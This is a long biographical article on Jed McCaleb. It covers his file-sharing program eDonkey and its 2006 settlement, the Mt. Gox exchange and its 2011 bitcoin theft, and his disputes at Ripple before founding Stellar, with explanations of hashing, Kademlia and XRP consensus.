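# Jed McCaleb: from eDonkey and Mt. Gox to Ripple, Stellar and philanthropy

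## Who is Jed McCaleb, and what did he build with eDonkey?

Jed McCaleb (born 1975) is an American programmer, entrepreneur and philanthropist. He wrote eDonkey2000, a file-sharing program released in 2000, and in 2010 he opened Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange. He then co-founded two organisations that develop digital currencies: the company now called Ripple, where he stopped working in 2013, and the nonprofit Stellar Development Foundation, which dates from 2014. He is Stellar's chief architect, a role he took when he stepped down as executive director (Stellar Development Foundation, 2019). In 2021 he founded Vast, which is developing space stations, and he ran it until August 2023, when he became its board chair and "tech fellow" (Vast, 2023). He also funds the Astera Institute, a research foundation he started in 2020, and the Navigation Fund, a grantmaker that began in November 2023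 according to EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund*. Astera Institute's *Leadership* page lists him as co-founder and chief executive for "Neuro & AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do intellectual tasks in general about as well as people can).

A few ideas recur in these ventures. In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers exchange data directly instead of through a central server. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from any piece of data. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. A ledger is a record of who holds what. A bank keeps its own ledger, but bitcoin, the digital currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched in 2009, has no bank to do this. Instead, thousands of computers in a peer-to-peer network each hold a copy of the ledger, so the network needs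 a way to determine which transactions to add next.

They settle it by mining, in which miners race to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger. Each miner collects recent transactions into a batch, adds an arbitrary number and computes the hash of the result. If the hash is not below a set target, the miner changes the number and tries again. The first to succeed adds the batch to the ledger and collects new bitcoins. Finding a number that works takes a huge amount of guessing, but checking one takes a single calculation, so strangers can verify the winner without trusting anybody. eDonkey had hashes and a peer-to-peer network at its core nearly a decade before bitcoin.

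### From Napster to MetaMachine

McCaleb comes from Arkansas. He studied physics at the University of California, Berkeley for about a year and dropped out in 1994, according to *The Piracy Arms Race*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times article that drew on interviews with him. He then spent six years in San Francisco, taking programming jobs for a few months at a time and quitting to write small Macintosh games. He called this period "a lot of misplaced effort". Then a friend showed him Napster, the first popular music-swapping service, which let users copy songs from one another's hard drives using an index on the company's servers. McCaleb quit his job at a PC-leasing firm to write something better in his apartment. eDonkey therefore began in San Francisco, although according to some biographies he went straight from Berkeley to New York. He moved to New York later, with the company.

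McCaleb told the Los Angeles Times that the appeal of Napster "wasn't free music at all". He liked that it joined everyone's disks into one "massive, massive hard drive". He said this while the record industry was suing companies like his, so his account deserves some skepticism, but it does fit the program he wrote. Most of eDonkey's design is about moving very large files reliably between unreliable machines.

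The first version of eDonkey came out in September 2000. MetaMachine, the company behind it, was a New York corporation founded in 2001, according to its president's testimony to a US Senate committee (Yagan, 2005, *Testimony of Sam Yagan*). Sam Yagan, who had co-founded the study-guide publisher SparkNotes and sold it to Barnes & Noble, joined McCaleb in 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ). He served as chief executive, while McCaleb was chief technology officer and kept writing the code. The business was tiny. DQ India's *A Hard Ride For eDonkey*, a reprint of Burt Helm's October 2005 BusinessWeek article, describes a dingy one-room office in Hoboken, New Jersey, and revenue of roughly $2 million. Two thirds of that came from advertisements in the free version. The company also sold an ad-free version for $19.95.

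### How eDonkey moved a large file

A film is hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few for a song, and on home connections in the early 2000s the sender's upload speed limited the transfer. McCaleb's solution was to let eDonkey users download different pieces of the same file from many people at once. *The eDonkey File-Sharing Network*, by Heckmann, Bock and colleagues, describes tests run partly on a German home line that could receive 768 kilobits per second but send only 128, so it would have taken six such senders at full speed to keep one such receiver busy.

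Take a film of 700 MB, about what fits on a CD. The program first cuts it into parts of exactly 9,728,000 bytes, the figure in aMule's *Concepts & Glossary* (aMule is a later program for the same network). If the film is 700,000,000 bytes long, that makes 71 full parts and a last one of 9,312,000 bytes, 72 in all. (Some programs count a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. A "700 MB" film is then slightly longer and has 76 parts.)

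Next the program computes a hash of each part with an algorithm called MD4, whose output is always 16 bytes. It joins the 72 hashes in order, which gives 1,152 bytes, and runs MD4 on them to get the file's hash. This hash and the file's size together identify the film everywhere on the network, whatever the file is called, as the aMule wiki's *FAQ eD2k-Kademlia* explains. Two people who hold the same film under different names therefore both count as sources for it, and a different film under the same name has a different hash.

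An ed2k link is a line of text containing a file's name, its size in bytes and its 32-character hash. Websites published lists of these links, and clicking one took a user straight to that exact file.

Anyone without a link had to search, which took two steps. The user's program sent the search words to an index server and got back matching file names, each with its hash. When the user picked a file, the program sent its hash to the server and received the addresses of people who had the file. The servers stored no files. *The eMule Protocol Specification* (Kulbak and Bickson, 2005) likens this central indexing to Napster's, although Napster ran its own index and eDonkey relied on volunteers running many separate servers.

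Then the program starts downloading different parts from different users, perhaps part 1 from one and part 40 from another. It also gets the list of 72 part hashes from one of these strangers, and checks the list by joining the hashes together and hashing the result, which must match the file's hash. As each part arrives, the program computes its hash and compares it with the one on the list. If part 40 has a single wrong bit, only that part, about 1.4% of the film, needs repair. Users can share each part as soon as they have finished downloading it, so the whole film can be available on the network when no single person has all of it.

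Most of the larger transfers that Heckmann and colleagues recorded ran at two to four kilobytes per second. At three kilobytes per second, our film would take about 65 hours to download from one source, but about six and a half hours from ten sources each running at that speed.

The average eDonkey user in the same study shared about 58 files with an average size of 217 MB, and the most wanted files were overwhelmingly films then in cinemas.

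The hashes also hampered firms such as Overpeer, which the entertainment industry paid to flood file-sharing networks with fake songs and films. According to the Los Angeles Times, eDonkey's checks kept these firms out until early 2004, when Overpeer found a way in after about three months of work, and even then the fakes did less damage than they had on the rival network Kazaa. In the summer of 2005, somebody hijacked eDonkey's search function so that searches for random words returned a strange mix of files from the same few users. McCaleb's team got around the attack within days, but he expected the attackers to get around the fix.

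### Overnet and the problem of the servers

eDonkey's index servers were its weak point because they were a bottleneck and sat in houses or data centres where the police could find them. Heckmann and colleagues counted roughly 220 servers in early 2002 and 47 in 2004, and noted that some operators had been in trouble with the police. They concluded that the whole network was shrinking, but this was probably wrong. Princeton CITP's *P2P Still Growing; Traffic Shifts to eDonkey* reports measurements by the firm CacheLogic showing that traffic was still moving to eDonkey in 2005. More likely, fewer servers were handling more users, which made each server a better target. In February 2006 Belgian police seized Razorback2, a server that usually had about a million users.

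MetaMachine's answer was Overnet, which did away with the servers by means of a distributed hash table, a way of spreading an index over many computers so that none has to hold all of it. Overnet used a design called Kademlia. (One of Kademlia's two inventors, David Mazières, later designed Stellar's consensus protocol.)

In Kademlia, every computer has an ID number, and every file hash is a number of the same length. The computers whose IDs are closest to a file's hash keep the record of who has that file. To measure the distance between two numbers, a program compares them bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and reads the result as a binary number. For example, if the numbers had four bits instead of 128 and the file's hash was 1011, a computer with ID 1001 would be at distance 0010, or 2. One with ID 1110 would be at distance 5, and one with ID 0011 at distance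 8, so computer 1001 would keep the record. In practice several of the nearest computers keep it, since home computers come and go. A program can find the record without a full list of participants. It sends its query to the closest computer it knows, gets back the address of a closer one, and repeats. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance, so about twenty steps are enough for a million computers. Keyword searches work the same way, because words can be hashed too.

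This design has no server to overload or shut down, and everyone who joins stores part of the index. However, searches are slower and more complicated.

MetaMachine had a legal advantage because it had nothing to switch off. Napster had run its own index, so a court could order it to police that index. When record labels told Yagan to control what eDonkey's users did, he replied that he could not do so "even if we wanted to". That was a decent defence as long as American courts focused on what a company could control.

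### The Grokster ruling and the settlement

By 2005 eDonkey was the most popular file-sharing network in the world. DQ India's reprint gives an average of 3 million people at any one time. Yagan cited estimates from CacheLogic that eDonkey had about half the global market, and from Sandvine that it accounted for 72% of file-sharing traffic in Germany and 80% in France. A year later, Cullen's *RIAA drops the dead eDonkey*, in The Register, quoted well over four million people at a time. These are all loose estimates, and it is often unclear whether they count only MetaMachine's own program or every program that could connect to the network.

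On 27 June 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a smaller file-sharing company. Until then the makers of such software had relied on the Betamax case of 1984, which protected a technology that had substantial lawful uses. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Because this test concerns intent, using a distributed hash table was no defence. Helm describes McCaleb and Yagan refreshing a web page that morning until the decision appeared. McCaleb, with a finger on the enter key, asked whether he should shut the site down immediately, but they decided to negotiate.

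The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sent cease-and-desist letters to seven companies, including MetaMachine, on 15 September, according to bit-tech's *eDonkey bites last carrot* (2005). The letters threatened executives and directors as well as the firms. On 28 September Yagan told the Senate Judiciary Committee that MetaMachine was giving up. His argument was mostly about the cost of litigation. Under the Betamax standard, he argued, a defendant could hope to get a lawsuit dismissed early. Once intent is the issue, the plaintiff can demand years of emails and business plans, and a small company goes broke before a court rules on the merits.

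MetaMachine had revenue of $2 million, so he was surely right about the cost. His confidence that the company would have won, which no court ever tested, seems less justified. MetaMachine had some legitimate business, including a promotion for the musician Steve Winwood and a venture that had acquired the rights to over 100 independent films. But the files people wanted most were new cinema releases, and MetaMachine earned most of its money by showing advertisements to the people downloading them. The Supreme Court had counted Grokster's advertising revenue against it.

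At the September 2005 hearing, Yagan announced that he planned to convert eDonkey's users to a closed, paid service as soon as he could settle with the RIAA. Some reference works date the end of eDonkey to that hearing, but in October the company was still offering its software and discussing a merger with iMesh, which had licences from the major labels. eDonkey ended on 12 September 2006, when the parties filed a settlement in federal court in New York. MetaMachine agreed to pay $30 million, about fifteen times the yearly revenue that Helm had reported. The company, Yagan and McCaleb agreed to stop distributing eDonkey, eDonkey2000 and Overnet at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EDonkey File-Sharing Network Is Shut Down*. The company also promised to take measures against file-sharing with copies that people already had. Cullen wrote that a court had ruled against eDonkey, but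 the parties had settled, and a judge had yet to approve the agreement.

The network carried on. Years earlier, volunteers had written eMule, a free open-source program that used eDonkey's protocol, and BetaNews' *eDonkey Firm to Pay RIAA $30 Million* (2006) reports that the vast majority of eDonkey's users had already moved to it. Yagan had complained to the Senate that eMule had no company to sue and no representative to negotiate with. McCaleb had warned in 2004 that filtered networks would achieve nothing if everyone left for unfiltered ones. *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009) describes an experiment two years after the settlement in which decoy computers that falsely advertised files logged hundreds of thousands of distinct users within weeks.

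Overnet depended on people running MetaMachine's program, because the eMule developers had built their own serverless network, which also used Kademlia but was incompatible with McCaleb's. Overnet lost its users as people stopped running the program, and the older system of index servers it was supposed to replace lasted longer.

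## What was his part in Mt. Gox?

McCaleb created the Mt. Gox exchange in 2010, ran it for about seven months and sold most of it in early 2011 to Mark Karpelès, a French developer living in Japan. Karpelès was in charge when it collapsed three years later with hundreds of thousands of bitcoins missing, most of which had disappeared under his management. But thieves had already taken about 80,000 from a server McCaleb was still running, and neither man told the customers.

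### From trading cards to bitcoin

In late 2006, a few months after the eDonkey settlement, McCaleb thought of a website where players of Magic: The Gathering Online, the computer version of a collectible card game, could trade their cards like stocks. In January 2007 he bought the address mtgox.com, short for "Magic: The Gathering Online eXchange". The card site ran for about three months around the end of that year before he decided it wasn't worth his time. In 2009 he used the address to advertise his own card game, The Far Wilds.

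In July 2010 he read about bitcoin on the technology news site Slashdot. Changing ordinary money into bitcoins was hard at the time, so he built an exchange and put it on the web address he already owned. It opened on 18 July 2010, although some biographies say late 2010. The card site had by then been closed for more than two years, although The Daily Beast's *Behind the Biggest Bitcoin Heist in History*, a 2016 article based on leaked emails and contracts, describes a card-trading platform where bitcoins gradually replaced the cards.

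### How the exchange worked

Suppose a bitcoin costs 50 cents and a customer wants 100 of them. She sends $50 to Mt. Gox's bank account, and the site adds $50 to her balance in its database. She then enters an order to buy 100 bitcoins at 50 cents or less. The software looks for a seller at that price who has already deposited 100 bitcoins with Mt. Gox. When it finds one, it moves $50 from the buyer's balance to the seller's and 100 bitcoins from the seller's balance to the buyer's.

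At this point the 100 coins are still in Mt. Gox's wallet, and bitcoin's own ledger has not changed. A database entry records that Mt. Gox owes the coins to the buyer. They move only if she asks to withdraw them.

Many customers never did, which made the exchange both convenient and dangerous. Spending bitcoins requires a private key, a secret number that authorises the payment. A wallet is a file of these keys. Anyone who copies it can spend the coins, and no bank can reverse the payment. Exchanges therefore keep only some coins in a "hot wallet", on a computer connected to the internet, and the rest offline in "cold storage".

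Customers may also not notice a theft for years. Their balances in the database stay the same when coins are stolen from the wallet, and the exchange can pay withdrawals out of new deposits until too many people want their coins at once. Mt. Gox held all of its customers' deposits, so they had far more to lose than eDonkey users did when a server failed.

### The sale to Karpelès

McCaleb emailed Karpelès on 18 January 2011 to ask if he wanted to buy the site. He wrote that he had "other projects I would like to devote more time to", and asked Karpelès to keep the offer quiet to avoid starting a panic. He suggested that the price could be very little up front plus a payout based on revenue. He added that an investment group wanted to put in around $158,000, so Karpelès could probably take over with some cash.

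They had signed an agreement by 3 February, according to The Daily Beast. McCaleb announced the sale in March, saying that the site needed more time than he could give it. This is probably why some sources date the sale to February and others to March. He kept a minority stake, which he still had when the exchange collapsed.

In the contract, McCaleb stated that he was uncertain whether the site complied with the laws of the United States or any other country. Karpelès also agreed to indemnify him, meaning he would cover the cost of any legal action against McCaleb over Mt. Gox. McCaleb had reason to want this protection, less than five years after the eDonkey settlement. However, an indemnity only determines whether the buyer or the seller pays, and doesn't stop customers from suing either of them.

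His stated reason for selling fits his next project, a digital currency without mining, which he started work on that same year. But the exchange had also had trouble that January, when somebody moved 9,500 bitcoins out of the account of Donald Raggio, a doctor in Mississippi. Zhao (2018), in *Mississippi Doctors Sued Mt. Gox for Bitcoin Loss Now Worth $133 Million*, reports that Raggio sued on 5 March 2014, three years and 54 days after the reported loss. That puts the loss at about 10 January 2011, eight days before McCaleb's email. The timing suggests that the loss may have influenced his decision to sell, but the evidence is weak, since the coins were worth less than $10,000 then and McCaleb helped Raggio look for them.

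### The thefts

WizSec's *The 80,000 stolen MtGox bitcoins* (2020) has the fullest list of what went missing. WizSec is a Tokyo security company that spent years matching Mt. Gox's leaked accounts against the public bitcoin ledger. The table adds Raggio's loss to the four thefts on that list.

| Date | Bitcoins | What happened | Who was in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | 9,500 | Somebody emptied one customer's account | McCaleb |
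| 1 March 2011 | About 80,000 | Hackers copied the hot wallet from McCaleb's server | McCaleb, during the handover |
| May 2011 | 300,000 | A thief took a side wallet from Karpelès's computer, then returned the coins | Karpelès |
| June 2011 | About 2,000 | Somebody got into McCaleb's old administrator account and crashed the market | Karpelès |
| September 2011 to 2013 | Over 600,000 | Thieves copied the hot wallet again and drained it gradually | Karpelès |

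The March theft matters most for judging McCaleb. WizSec found only one large transaction in the whole ledger that took coins out of Mt. Gox without a matching entry in its accounts. It left only a fraction of a bitcoin in the hot wallet, which a customer making a normal withdrawal could hardly have done by chance.

The addresses used also show that somebody was almost certainly running a second copy of Mt. Gox's wallet. When someone spends bitcoins, the software sends the leftover amount, called change, to a fresh address belonging to the same owner. The software of the time prepared the keys for the next 100 fresh addresses in advance and stored them in the wallet file, so a copy of the file would start by using the same addresses in the same order. At 17:30 UTC on 1 March, Mt. Gox's wallet sent the change from an ordinary withdrawal to the next address on its list. At 19:26 the unexplained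 transaction used an address that had already received change, which Mt. Gox's software never did by itself. In June 2020 the coins were still where the thieves had sent them.

The hackers may have got in through the blogging software WordPress, which was running on the same machine as the exchange. Running both on one machine was careless of McCaleb, although no one's wallet file had password protection in early 2011. He had sensibly moved most of the customers' coins into a separate wallet he held in preparation for the sale, so the thieves got only about a third of the total.

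The Daily Beast concludes that Karpelès "bought a company already missing tens of thousands of bitcoins" and found out shortly after the handover. WizSec's dates don't quite support this. Karpelès signed on 3 February, and the theft happened on 1 March. McCaleb told him on 3 March in a chat message that "something bad happened", and Karpelès helped him secure the server. The theft came after Karpelès had signed but before he had taken full control, so McCaleb did not sell him an exchange with a hidden shortfall.

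Mt. Gox's customers didn't know about the loss. According to WizSec, the first public mention came five years later, when journalists published emails in connection with Karpelès's criminal trial. The Daily Beast reported that Karpelès had signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred him from discussing it.

### "Maybe you don't really need to worry"

On 28 April 2011 McCaleb emailed Karpelès about what to do. He wrote that he couldn't tell how serious it would be to owe 80,000 bitcoins if the price went to $100, but that Mt. Gox should have earned plenty of bitcoins by then. He also thought the exchange's total holdings would probably never fall below 80,000, and concluded, "So maybe you don't really need to worry about it."

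He suggested several ways to fill the gap. Karpelès could slowly buy bitcoins with dollars held by something called "Gox Bot", buy a large block at once, or bring in investors. He acknowledged that the large purchase was "really just moving the BTC debt to the USD side". Mt. Gox would owe customers dollars it didn't have instead of bitcoins it didn't have, and would come out ahead only if the price rose. His last suggestion was that Karpelès could mine the missing coins.

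This was bad advice. McCaleb's argument that the balance would never fall below 80,000 holds only if customers never all want their coins back, and they are most likely to want them when they hear that some are missing. The gap was also cheap to fill that spring. The Daily Beast values 80,000 bitcoins at about $62,400 in April 2011 and over $800,000 by 2 June. Bitcoin did pass $100 in 2013, which made the same debt more than $8 million. It is unclear whether Karpelès followed any of the suggestions.

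### Mt. Gox under Karpelès

On 19 June 2011 a flood of fraudulent sell orders pushed the price of bitcoin on Mt. Gox down to one cent for a few minutes. Users' details, including hashed passwords, had leaked online shortly before. Some reports blame an auditor's compromised computer, but WizSec says the intruder used McCaleb's administrator account, which was still active more than three months after the handover. McCaleb may have been careless with the password, but Karpelès was responsible for closing the account.

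Karpelès responded by moving most of the coins offline, into safe deposit boxes at banks around Tokyo. He never checked whether the coins in the boxes and the hot wallet added up to what Mt. Gox owed. The man who handled the company's accounts told The Daily Beast that he had asked several times for such a check, and that Karpelès called it a pain and said bringing the coins online to count them was too risky. Counting them didn't require bringing them online, because anyone can look up an address's balance on bitcoin's public ledger without touching the keys.

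Without that check, thieves who copied the hot wallet on 11 September 2011 could keep taking coins for about two years. Bitcoin's developers released password-protected wallets later that September.

Meanwhile Mt. Gox grew to handle 70% of all bitcoin trading, over 100,000 bitcoins a day, according to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking. US authorities seized about $5 million from its accounts in 2013, and former employees have blamed this for its downfall. The seizure probably made things worse, but the amount was tiny compared with the value of the missing bitcoins.

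### Collapse and repayment

Mt. Gox stopped all bitcoin withdrawals on 7 February 2014 and blamed a bug in the bitcoin software. It went offline on 24 February and filed for bankruptcy protection in Tokyo four days later. It reported losing almost 750,000 of its customers' bitcoins and about 100,000 of its own, together about 7% of all bitcoins in existence. In March it found about 200,000 in an old wallet, which left 650,000 missing. The 80,000 from McCaleb's server would be about an eighth of the missing bitcoins.

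Japanese police arrested Karpelès in 2015. In March 2019 the Tokyo District Court convicted him of falsifying data to inflate Mt. Gox's holdings and gave him a suspended 30-month sentence. It acquitted him of embezzlement and breach of trust. None of the charges concerned the theft of the missing coins.

The creditors' position then improved as bitcoin's price rose. When the liquidation began in April 2014, bitcoin had fallen to $483, and Mt. Gox's remaining 202,185 coins were worth about $98 million. By late May 2017 the price was nearly $2,200, and Fortune reports that the coins were worth more than everything Mt. Gox owed. In an ordinary liquidation any surplus goes to the shareholders, which on paper meant mainly Karpelès's company and, to a lesser extent, McCaleb. Instead the case moved to civil rehabilitation, which let creditors receive bitcoins rather than the cash value of their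 claims. They approved a repayment plan in October 2021.

Repayments in bitcoin began in 2024, and more than 19,500 creditors had received coins by March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the trustee, Nobuaki Kobayashi, announced that the deadline had moved from 31 October 2026 to 31 October 2027. In *Mt. Gox Repayment Timeline*, Nygaard (2026) counts this as the fourth extension and cites an estimate that the estate still holds about 34,387 bitcoins. The estate paid out about three quarters of its bitcoins in the first year of repayments and has moved very little since.

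### The claims against McCaleb

Raggio and his son sued both McCaleb and Karpelès. The defendants argued that they had missed Mississippi's time limit, and Karpelès also argued that he had acquired Mt. Gox's assets but not its liabilities. That seems inconsistent with a contract in which he had agreed to indemnify McCaleb. In November 2017 the court refused to rule for the defendants without a trial, and they appealed the following month, which is where Zhao's account ends.

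McCaleb nearly settled with a much larger group in 2014. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck describes a proposed deal with US and Canadian customers in which the investment group Sunlot would buy Mt. Gox for one bitcoin and the customers would get a 16.5% stake. The customers would release McCaleb from their claims, and he would help them pursue Karpelès and the other remaining defendants. The purchase needed the Tokyo court's approval and never went through. A separate Illinois case against Karpelès and others continued, but Duane Morris' *U.S. Federal Lawsuit by Mt. Gox Customers Cannot Proceed as a Class* reports that the customers could not proceed as a class of more than 30,000.

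In May 2019, two former traders, Joseph Jones and Peter Steinmetz, made the most direct accusation against McCaleb when they sued him in California for fraudulent and negligent misrepresentation. They alleged that he knew of serious security problems and, "rather than secure the exchange", sold most of his interest and helped the buyers conceal the problems, according to the complaint quoted in Finance Magnates' *Mt. Gox Founder Faces Lawsuit for Misrepresentation of Exchange*. The press apparently did not report how the case ended.

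Parts of this complaint look weak. CoinDesk's *Mt Gox Founder Hit With Lawsuit Over Alleged Fraudulent Misrepresentation* reports an allegation that McCaleb did not follow up on the January 2011 breaches. But the court documents in the Raggio case show him helping to investigate, which led to a suspect called "Baron", who denied everything after the exchange froze his account. Jones and Steinmetz lost their coins only in 2014, after Karpelès had run the exchange for three years and failed to notice a far larger theft.

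The charge of concealment is much stronger. If McCaleb had announced the March 2011 theft, customers could have decided for themselves whether to leave their coins with Mt. Gox, and somebody might have replaced the missing coins while they were still cheap. Disclosure would also have put pressure on the exchange to count its coins, which could have helped Karpelès catch the next theft. McCaleb kept quiet, and in the April email he advised his successor that the debt might never matter.

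McCaleb told Ars Technica in May 2014 that he had lost around $50,000 when the site collapsed. This is decent evidence that he didn't expect it to fail, since he could have taken his money out. But it doesn't affect the complaint about 2011, when he knew the exchange was short of coins and its customers didn't.

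## Why did he leave Ripple and start Stellar?

McCaleb stopped working at Ripple in June 2013 after falling out with Chris Larsen, the chief executive he had recruited. In July 2014 he launched Stellar, which first ran on a modified copy of Ripple's software. But Stellar belonged to a nonprofit, which promised to give away most of Stellar's currency. McCaleb kept most of his 9 billion XRP, the currency of Ripple's ledger, and selling it over the next eight years made him a billionaire.

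### Bitcoin without mining

In May 2011, two months after announcing the sale of Mt. Gox, McCaleb started a thread called "Bitcoin without mining" on the forum BitcoinTalk. He wanted a digital currency that didn't need bitcoin's expensive computing race. He recruited two programmers, David Schwartz and Arthur Britto, and together they wrote what is now the XRP Ledger.

The hard part was stopping people from spending the same money twice. Suppose Alice has 100 XRP and sends all of it to Bob and all of it to Carol at the same moment. Some servers receive Bob's payment first and others receive Carol's. An open vote among the servers wouldn't reliably settle which payment counts, because a cheat could set up a thousand servers and cast a thousand votes. Bitcoin solves this by requiring computing power for each attempt to extend the ledger. In the XRP Ledger, each server has a list of other servers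 that its operator trusts not to defraud it, and it ignores all others. The cheat's thousand servers have no influence unless other operators add them to their lists.

The servers then vote in rounds. Suppose there are ten servers, all on one another's lists, and six received Alice's payment to Bob first and four received her payment to Carol first. Each server sends out the set of transactions it proposes to add. In the first round, a transaction needs support from about half the list. The payment to Carol has only 40%, so the four servers drop it and switch to Bob's. The required share rises with each round, and a server treats the result as final once 80% of its list agrees. The process takes three to five seconds. The payment to Carol then fails because Alice has no XRP left.

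How well this works depends on the lists. In January 2018 BitMEX Research, the research arm of the exchange BitMEX, installed the software and found that it downloaded a list of five servers, all Ripple's, and needed four to agree. Its report, *The Ripple Story* (2018), concludes that Ripple was "essentially in complete control" of the ledger. Users could choose their own lists, but there was no evidence that many did. If two users chose completely different lists, each could see 80% agreement on a different ledger.

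The voting does bring servers into agreement when their lists overlap enough, so BitMEX Research went too far in suggesting that it doesn't. But lists that people choose independently may not overlap enough. The easy way to ensure that they do is for everybody to use the same recommended list, which gives a lot of power to its publisher, for years Ripple.

### OpenCoin and the 100 billion XRP

Mining also distributes new bitcoins. XRP has no mining, so the founders had to decide who would get the coins, and most of McCaleb's later disputes with Ripple came from that decision.

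In 2012 McCaleb hired Larsen, who had co-founded the online lenders E-Loan and Prosper and taken E-Loan public. That September, McCaleb, Larsen and Britto founded the company that was soon renamed OpenCoin, then Ripple Labs in 2013 and Ripple in 2015. The name Ripple came from Ryan Fugger, a programmer who had been running a payment network called RipplePay since 2004. In RipplePay, people lent to those they trusted, and a payment travelled along a chain of such loans. BitMEX Research says McCaleb joined Fugger's project in May 2011, but it probably confuses this with the forum thread. Fugger (2012), in *Ripple.com and taking the project to the next level*, announced on 28 November 2012 that he had been talking to McCaleb and Larsen for "the past few months" and had agreed to let them use the name.

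The software created all 100 billion XRP at the start and could never create more. The founders kept 20 billion and gave 80 billion to the company, which planned to give some away and sell the rest to pay its costs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued Ripple and two of its executives, though not McCaleb, for selling XRP without registering it as a security. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2020), Larsen and an unnamed co-founder, evidently McCaleb, got 9 billion each and a third founder got 2 billion. BitMEX Research puts the shares at 9.5, 9.5 and 1 billion, but McCaleb and Ripple have both said he got 9 billion.

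In letters that BitMEX Research reprints, Jesse Powell wrote that McCaleb and Larsen "stole company assets" by allocating XRP to themselves without asking investors. Powell, who runs the exchange Kraken, was an early investor in Ripple and a friend of McCaleb's. The founders said they had divided up the XRP before the company existed. Powell answered that the developers had since reset the ledger several times, so the XRP people used dated from December 2012 and was made with the company's resources.

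The SEC also says the final XRP was created in December 2012, three months after the company was founded, which supports Powell's account of the timing. That doesn't settle who owned the XRP, since the founders might have agreed on the split beforehand. The ledger can't settle it either, because a bug in January 2013 destroyed the records of its first 32,570 updates. In a 2014 email that the SEC quotes, Larsen justified his XRP differently, as compensation for taking on the legal risk that regulators would treat it as a security.

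### The break with Larsen

*The Stand is Finally Out of Tacos*, Ripple's blog post marking the end of McCaleb's XRP sales, briefly attributes his departure to a difference between his vision and the company's.

In February 2015, the New York Observer reported that McCaleb had tried to have Larsen removed at a meeting and lost the vote 5–1, according to CoinDesk's *'Bad Blood' Between Ripple and Stellar Aired in Tell-All Report* (2015). Roger Ver, an early investor, told the Observer that everyone had "begged Jed not to make us choose between him and Chris". The Observer also reported that the payments company Stripe had nearly bought Ripple for $13 million before the turmoil. McCaleb said the article was full of inaccuracies and too biased to be worth commenting on. Several other people complained that it had misrepresented them, so its details deserve some caution.

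Powell took McCaleb's side. When he resigned from Ripple's board on 24 May 2014, he said that the vision he and McCaleb had shared for the project was now "lost". He also said that he had asked both founders to return their XRP to the company, and that McCaleb had agreed but Larsen had refused. Ripple's lawyer then sent Powell a cease-and-desist letter, as Pick reported in *The drama continues at Ripple as Powell publicizes Cease and Desist Letter* (2014). In the letter, which BitMEX Research quotes, the lawyer maintained that Larsen was willing to return most of his XRP. Powell replied that Larsen had offered only to lend part of it.

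These accounts all fit a power struggle that Larsen won, but none clearly explains what he and McCaleb disagreed about. If Powell is right, the disagreement may have been partly about the founders' XRP. However, McCaleb seems to have been willing to give his share back only if Larsen did the same, because two days before Powell resigned, McCaleb announced that he would sell it.

### Selling the XRP

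McCaleb's forum post of 22 May 2014, titled "Selling my XRP", caused the price of XRP to crash. Bank Innovation (2014) reported a fall of 65% in 24 hours, to $0.003516. At that price, his original 9 billion XRP would have been worth about $32 million, roughly the same as all the XRP then in public hands. He had already given some away, but the market could not have absorbed the rest at anything like that price.

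Some XRP holders still accuse McCaleb of trying to hurt them by announcing that he would sell his XRP. He replied in 2025 that he had told people so that they could sell before he did, and that the alternative was to sell in secret, according to CoinGape. This is a good answer, and in this case he treated XRP's buyers better than he had treated Mt. Gox's customers after the 2011 theft.

In August 2014 he and Ripple agreed on limits to his sales, which they replaced in February 2016 after a lawsuit. BitMEX Research lists both sets of terms:

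| Year of the agreement | From August 2014 | From February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 a week | 0.5% of average daily trading volume |
| 2 and 3 | $20,000 a week | 0.75% |
| 4 | $20,000 a week | 1% |
| 5 and 6 | 750 million XRP a year | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1 billion XRP a year | 1.5% |
| Later | 2 billion XRP a year | 1.5% |

The first agreement would have let him sell no more than about $3.6 million worth of XRP in four years. It covered about 7.5 billion XRP, of which 5.5 billion was his own and 2 billion was in his children's names. It left out 1.5 billion that he had given to charities and other relatives, according to allegations summarised in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Motions to Strike and Motion to Dismiss*.

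The lawsuit was about that exception. In March 2015 Ripple bought 96 million XRP for $1,038,172 from McCaleb's cousin Jacob Stephenson, who spent most of the money on Stellar's currency. Ripple then demanded its money back, claiming that McCaleb controlled the account and that the sale broke the agreement. The dollars were on Ripple's network as IOUs from Bitstamp, an exchange. Bitstamp froze them on 31 March and asked the court the next day to decide who owned them, according to CoinDesk's *$1 Million Legal Fight Ensnares Ripple, Bitstamp and Jed McCaleb*. McCaleb said that his relatives had received the XRP as gifts before the agreement and that he was "100% sure" he had done nothing wrong.

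Stellar's foundation joined the case and alleged that Ripple had set a trap. It said that the agreed price was $963,424, but that Ripple's agent had paid $74,748 extra and asked Stephenson to send it back, which made XRP look more valuable than it was. The judge dismissed Stellar's claims against Bitstamp and its lawyer, but never ruled on whether Ripple had done this or whether McCaleb had broken the agreement.

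Both sides presented the February 2016 settlement as a success. McCaleb wrote that it showed he had "fully complied" with the earlier agreement, as quoted in CoinDesk's *Ripple Settles $1 Million Lawsuit With Former Executive and Founder*. A settlement can't show that, but the outcome looks better for him than for Ripple. Under the same court's *Amended Joint Stipulation and Order to Dismiss This Action With Prejudice* (2016), Stellar's foundation got the remaining $942,138 and Ripple kept the XRP, so the sale Ripple had wanted to undo essentially stood. Ripple also agreed to pay Bitstamp's legal fees. In return, McCaleb sold his shares in Ripple and committed 2 billion XRP to charity. He still owned the remaining 5.3 billion, but it went into escrow and Ripple controlled its release.

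### A fortune by accident

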